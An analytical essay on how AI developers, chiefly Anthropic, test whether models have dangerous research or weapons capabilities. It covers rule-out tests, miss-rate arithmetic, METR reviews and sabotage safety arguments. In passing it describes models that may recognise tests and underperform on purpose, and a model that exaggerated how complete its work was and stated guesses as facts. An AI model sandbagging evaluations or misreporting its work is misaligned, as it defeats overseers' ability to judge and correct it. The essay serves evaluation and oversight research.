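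Asking for arguments works only if someone can reject a bad one. Outside review can expose weak reasoning. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. However, METR could only publish its disagreement. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate for the whole industry.

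A policy can fix the date of the next assessment, because that date doesn't depend on which abilities a model acquires first. Version 3.4 requires a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy can leave the judgment about danger flexible, as long as the developer does not make it alone. This avoids judging models with uneven abilities too early, while preventing the developer from delaying their assessment.

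Fixed limits on AI research itself would be harder to write. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers would have to define the speed they were limiting. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up is 1.1 to 2.9 times, so Anthropic could have been well within a legal limit of twice the previous pace or far over it.

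## Using an easier test to rule out a dangerous capability

Once a developer has set a threshold, it has to find out whether a model has reached it. A direct test may be slow, expensive or dangerous in itself. To learn whether a model can replace a junior researcher, for example, a company might have to give it a researcher's job for months. Developers therefore often use a rule-out test, an easier test whose failure they take as evidence that a more dangerous ability is absent. The reasoning has four steps:

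1. Testing for the dangerous ability directly would cost too much.
2. Any system with the dangerous ability also has a certain easier one.
3. This system fails a test of the easier ability.
4. It therefore lacks the dangerous ability.

Step 2 is true only if the two abilities form a cumulative scale. This is a safe assumption for swimmers, since nobody who struggles to finish one length of a pool can swim the English Channel. It is less safe for AI systems, which can skip levels. If a system has the dangerous ability without the easier one, the developer will wrongly clear it and may release it without the safeguards it needs.

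### The 2 to 8 hour checkpoint

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic would test for a "checkpoint" before testing for either of the policy's AI research thresholds, AI R&D-4 (automating an entry-level researcher's job) and AI R&D-5 (dramatically accelerating AI progress). The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considered failure to reach the checkpoint "sufficient to rule out" both thresholds. If a model reached it, Anthropic would start testing for the thresholds, publish an update and aim to have ASL-3 security nearly in place.

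The inference is strong for AI R&D-4. Junior researchers at an AI company routinely do tasks like these, so a system that can't do them can't do the whole job. The inference is weaker for AI R&D-5, which Anthropic defined by the pace of progress instead of by a job. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and AI R&D-5 meant two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold. A model might contribute a lot to that growth by finding better training algorithms, because it can make thousands of attempts and a computer can score each one. It could conceivably do this while being poor at ordinary software work. Anthropic wrote the rule for a single AI research threshold and kept it for both when it split that threshold in two.

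Anthropic required its full set of tests only after a fourfold rise in effective compute, after six months of improvements following a model's main training, or when the official in charge of the policy ordered them. The first two triggers relied on a similar inference, that a model without much overall improvement has not gained a dangerous ability. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of subjects such as coding and science, so a sharp gain in one dangerous skill could have little effect on the total.

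The two triggers also left a gap, because a model could fall just short of both. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after the main training amounted to a factor of three a year, or about 1.7 in six months. Such a model could therefore be nearly 4 × 1.7, or about seven, times ahead of the last one tested, which is more than the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first policy.

### What happened when models passed

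When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had two tests for the checkpoint. The first was a set of 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. A model had to solve over half of them to pass, and Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6. The second was a METR task, writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The passing threshold was success in 20% of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33%.

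Anthropic decided that the METR task could no longer rule anything out and relied on harder tests of AI research. This was reasonable, since passing an easier test does not prove that a model is dangerous, and the policy called for harder tests at that point. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of small research projects, and Anthropic was confident that any score below 0.6 ruled out AI R&D-4. Four researchers also spent over two hours each trying the model on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague. But if a developer drops every test that a model passes, the developer will never get a test result that gives it a reason to stop.

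The harder tests were useful for only a few months. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 on the research projects, just above the threshold. It had solved 21 of the software problems, just under half of a set that now numbered 45. It had also passed most of a second set of research tasks. In one of these it made a piece of code run 252 times faster, well above the threshold of 100.

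Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached AI R&D-4, relying partly on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude for coding. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level job. The survey's other condition was a median productivity gain below 3x. The median reported gain was 2x, but the mean was 3.2x, so Anthropic would have missed the condition if it had used the mean.

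Anthropic explained that its tests covered short, well-defined parts of a researcher's job. It expected Opus 4.5 to struggle to stay on course for several weeks or to collaborate with colleagues. That is plausible, but it relies on judgment about abilities the tests did not measure. Anthropic also promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It would then meet its policy's requirements without deciding whether a model was just above or just below AI R&D-4.

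By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Its main argument for placing Claude Mythos 5.1 below the new research threshold was that employees had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In July, it had also argued that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff.

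In 16 months, Anthropic's case shifted from scores on fixed tests to the experience of its own staff. That experience covers much more of what researchers do, but outsiders can't easily check it.

### How much does a failed test prove?

How much failing the easier test proves depends on the miss rate, which is the share of systems with the dangerous ability that fail the test. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having the ability, and systems without it fail the test 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 have the ability and 900 do not, and 720 of those 900 fail.

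| Miss rate | Dangerous systems that fail | All systems that fail | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 720 | 0% |
| 5% | 5 | 725 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 30 | 750 | 4% |
| 80% | 80 | 800 | 10% |

In general, if p is the starting chance of danger, m the miss rate and h the share of harmless systems that fail:

chance of danger after a failure = p × m ÷ [p × m + (1 − p) × h]

Failing the easier test rules out the danger completely only if the miss rate is zero, which a cumulative scale guarantees. If dangerous and harmless systems fail equally often, as in the bottom row, the test is worthless. To get the chance of danger below 1%, a developer needs a miss rate of about 7% or less.

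The starting chance that a model has the dangerous capability matters just as much. If it is 40% instead of 10%, a model that fails the test still has a 4% chance of having the capability when the miss rate is 5%, and a 20% chance when the miss rate is 30%. Getting that chance below 1% requires a miss rate of about 1.2%. As AI improves, dangerous capabilities become more likely, so failing the same test becomes less reassuring.

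### Estimating the miss rate

The most direct way to measure the miss rate, the share of dangerous systems that fail the easier test, is to give that test to systems known to have the dangerous ability. At first no such systems exist, and later there are too few for a precise estimate. If 20 dangerous systems all passed the easier test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% with the same confidence would take 59 systems, all passing. These calculations also assume that the systems are independent, but models from one developer share much of their training.

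A developer can instead look at harmless abilities, or at tests it already runs, and count how often models pass a harder test but fail an easier one. Anthropic's cybersecurity results for Opus 4 include some examples. Anthropic sorted the challenges by a difficulty score, based on factors such as code complexity and the expertise required, and gave the model 30 attempts at each. In reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code, Opus 4 solved the only hard challenge but failed both medium ones and two of the five easy ones. In cryptography, it solved two of the nine hard challenges but failed three of the seven easy ones.

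These examples probably overstate how often a good rule-out test would miss a dangerous capability. A test with many tasks averages out the oddities of each one, and difficulty scores like these are only estimates. Still, the examples suggest that failing a single easy task is weak evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

A model can also fail a test of something it can do. On the set of research projects, Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which got 0.440. Anthropic thought this might be partly because it had designed the prompts mainly for Sonnet 3.7. If so, a miss rate measured on Sonnet 3.7 would have been too low for Opus 4. Refusals can also lower scores. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse some biology tasks, so Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version without the training that makes models refuse. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to test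 models without such training and to consider what attackers could achieve with better prompts, tools and further training.

Past models are a poor guide to a new one that differs from them in kind. In April 2026, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. After a leap like that, evaluators can't assume that the new model has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two limitations of its safety case: capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognizes a test could fail it on purpose, and evaluators couldn't predict this from the results of earlier models that always tried their best.

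Developers could also look for misses by training one copy of a model intensively on a difficult but harmless skill, then checking whether it also has the easier skills that supposedly come first. If it doesn't, the order depends on how the model was trained, and developers should assume a higher miss rate for any model trained in a new way.

### Comparing the alternatives

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
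|---|---|---|
| Several different easier tests | low, but more false alarms | one cause can make a system fail them all |
| Direct tests of the harmful task | high, and sometimes unsafe | they usually cover only part of the task |
| Studies of how much a model helps people | high, often needing experts for days | few participants, and results that depend on the conditions |
| Safety margins | more false alarms and earlier safeguards | nobody knows how large the margin should be |
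| Written safety arguments | months of work by staff and reviewers | someone has to judge whether the argument is good |

Using several easier tests helps most if a developer clears a system only when it fails all of them. Suppose a dangerous system has a 30% chance of failing each of three tests, a harmless system has an 80% chance, and the results are independent. A dangerous system then fails all three only 2.7% of the time, and the chance that a system is dangerous falls from 4% after one failure to 0.6% after three. However, about half of all harmless systems pass at least one of the three tests and need a closer look, compared with a fifth when there is only one test.

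The improvement is smaller if the tests share a flaw. If 10% of dangerous systems fail every test because of a bad setup, and these failures are included in the 30%, the chance of danger after three failures is 2.3%. The tests should therefore differ in their tools and prompts as well as their subjects. Opus 4 would not have been cleared under this rule because it passed one of its two checkpoint tests.

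Direct tests need a much weaker assumption about the order of capabilities. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 did not. The test can only rule out this capability, because diagnosing problems is an essential part of the job but not all of it. Scores can still be misleading. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, possibly because it ended its investigations sooner.

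Developers can also choose tests of abilities that AI tends to acquire late. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was especially strong at tasks with clear scores and plenty of feedback, but below expert level at open-ended research and at evaluating arguments. METR later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose results can be verified. Models are therefore likely to pass tests that a computer can grade first. A test of research judgment would remain useful for longer if the dangerous ability requires such judgment, but people would have to grade it.

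For weapons, the real task is usually too dangerous to test, so developers measure parts of it. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests because it doubts that the results meaningfully predict whether the model's designs would work.

**Studies of how much a model helps people** suit uneven systems particularly well, because a model that fails a test on its own may still be dangerous when used by someone with the skill it lacks. In a trial for Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates wrote a plan for a difficult virology task, using either the model or only the internet. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just below the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as an important warning sign.

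The result was too close to the line to be very reassuring. From the published figures, the group without the model must have averaged about 0.339. If it had averaged just under 0.334, the ratio would have been above two. Participants also had four days, compared with two in the trial for Opus 4, so the two trials' scores are not directly comparable. But Anthropic considered its line very cautious. Plans written with the model still contained an average of 5.8 critical errors, and a single one would probably make a plan unworkable.

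Asking people how much a model helps them is easier but less reliable. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but METR suspects this was an overestimate.

**Safety margins** set the bar for concern below the level at which danger is likely. Suppose a lower pass mark cuts the miss rate from 30% to 10%, but raises the share of harmless systems that pass, and so are flagged, from 20% to 50%. The chance that a system is dangerous after failing the test then falls from 4% to about 2%. The lower mark helps catch dangerous systems that are somewhat weak at the easier ability, but it can't catch one that lacks the ability altogether.

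Anthropic used another kind of margin for Opus 4.5. Versions of the model from different stages of training had different strengths, some in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomy, so Anthropic based its final assessment on the highest scores from any version. This overstates what any single version can do, but it keeps a weakness in one version from hiding a strength in another.

A written safety argument can succeed even if the model has the dangerous ability. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its training process was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, that its tests had found no such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It then argued that monitoring and security would manage the remaining risk. A reader who doubts one of these claims may still be reassured by the others.

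However, the argument relied partly on Anthropic's experience with an earlier model, Opus 4.5, which was similar in training and ability and had shown no serious warning signs. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. A model that differs greatly from its predecessors would need a new argument, just as it would need a new estimate of the miss rate.

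Written arguments are also slow to prepare. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* focused on the risk as of early summer 2025, but the company did not finish the main draft until August 20, and it made further changes after an internal team and METR reviewed it. Reviewers need access to confidential evidence too. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers without that access have to decide whether to trust the people who had it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, did not trust them and accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about the risk from automated research.

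### Keeping cheap tests as alarms

Passing an easier test can be a good reason to test a system thoroughly, even when failing it is not enough to rule out danger. In the example with 1,000 systems and a miss rate of 5%, 275 systems pass the easier test and 95 of them are dangerous. A pass raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 35%, which easily justifies a thorough test. The other five dangerous systems are among the 725 that fail, and the developer will find them only if it also tests some of those thoroughly.

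This suggests that a developer should run the thorough test sooner if a model passes the easier one, but should still run it eventually if the model fails. Version 2.2 came close to this rule, since it required a full assessment after six months of improvements regardless of the easier tests' results. But for AI research, Anthropic could end that assessment at the checkpoint, because it counted failing the checkpoint as enough to rule out the capability. Under the rule, Anthropic would also have run some direct tests on models that failed the checkpoint, especially those trained in new ways.

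Developers can also run cheap tests often, including on unfinished models. A developer could test every few weeks during training to get an early warning of a sudden improvement, and save expert studies for the versions that matter most.

Once every new model passes an easier test, the test is not much use as a warning, and Anthropic's automated research tasks had reached that point by 2026. Old tests can still reveal problems with the testing itself. If a new and generally stronger model fails a test its predecessor passed, the likely explanations are a bad setup, refusals or deliberate underperformance, and the developer should find out which before trusting the model's other results. Anthropic investigated when Opus 4 scored below Sonnet 3.7 on the research projects. Running a few old tests on each new model takes little effort and can catch such cases.
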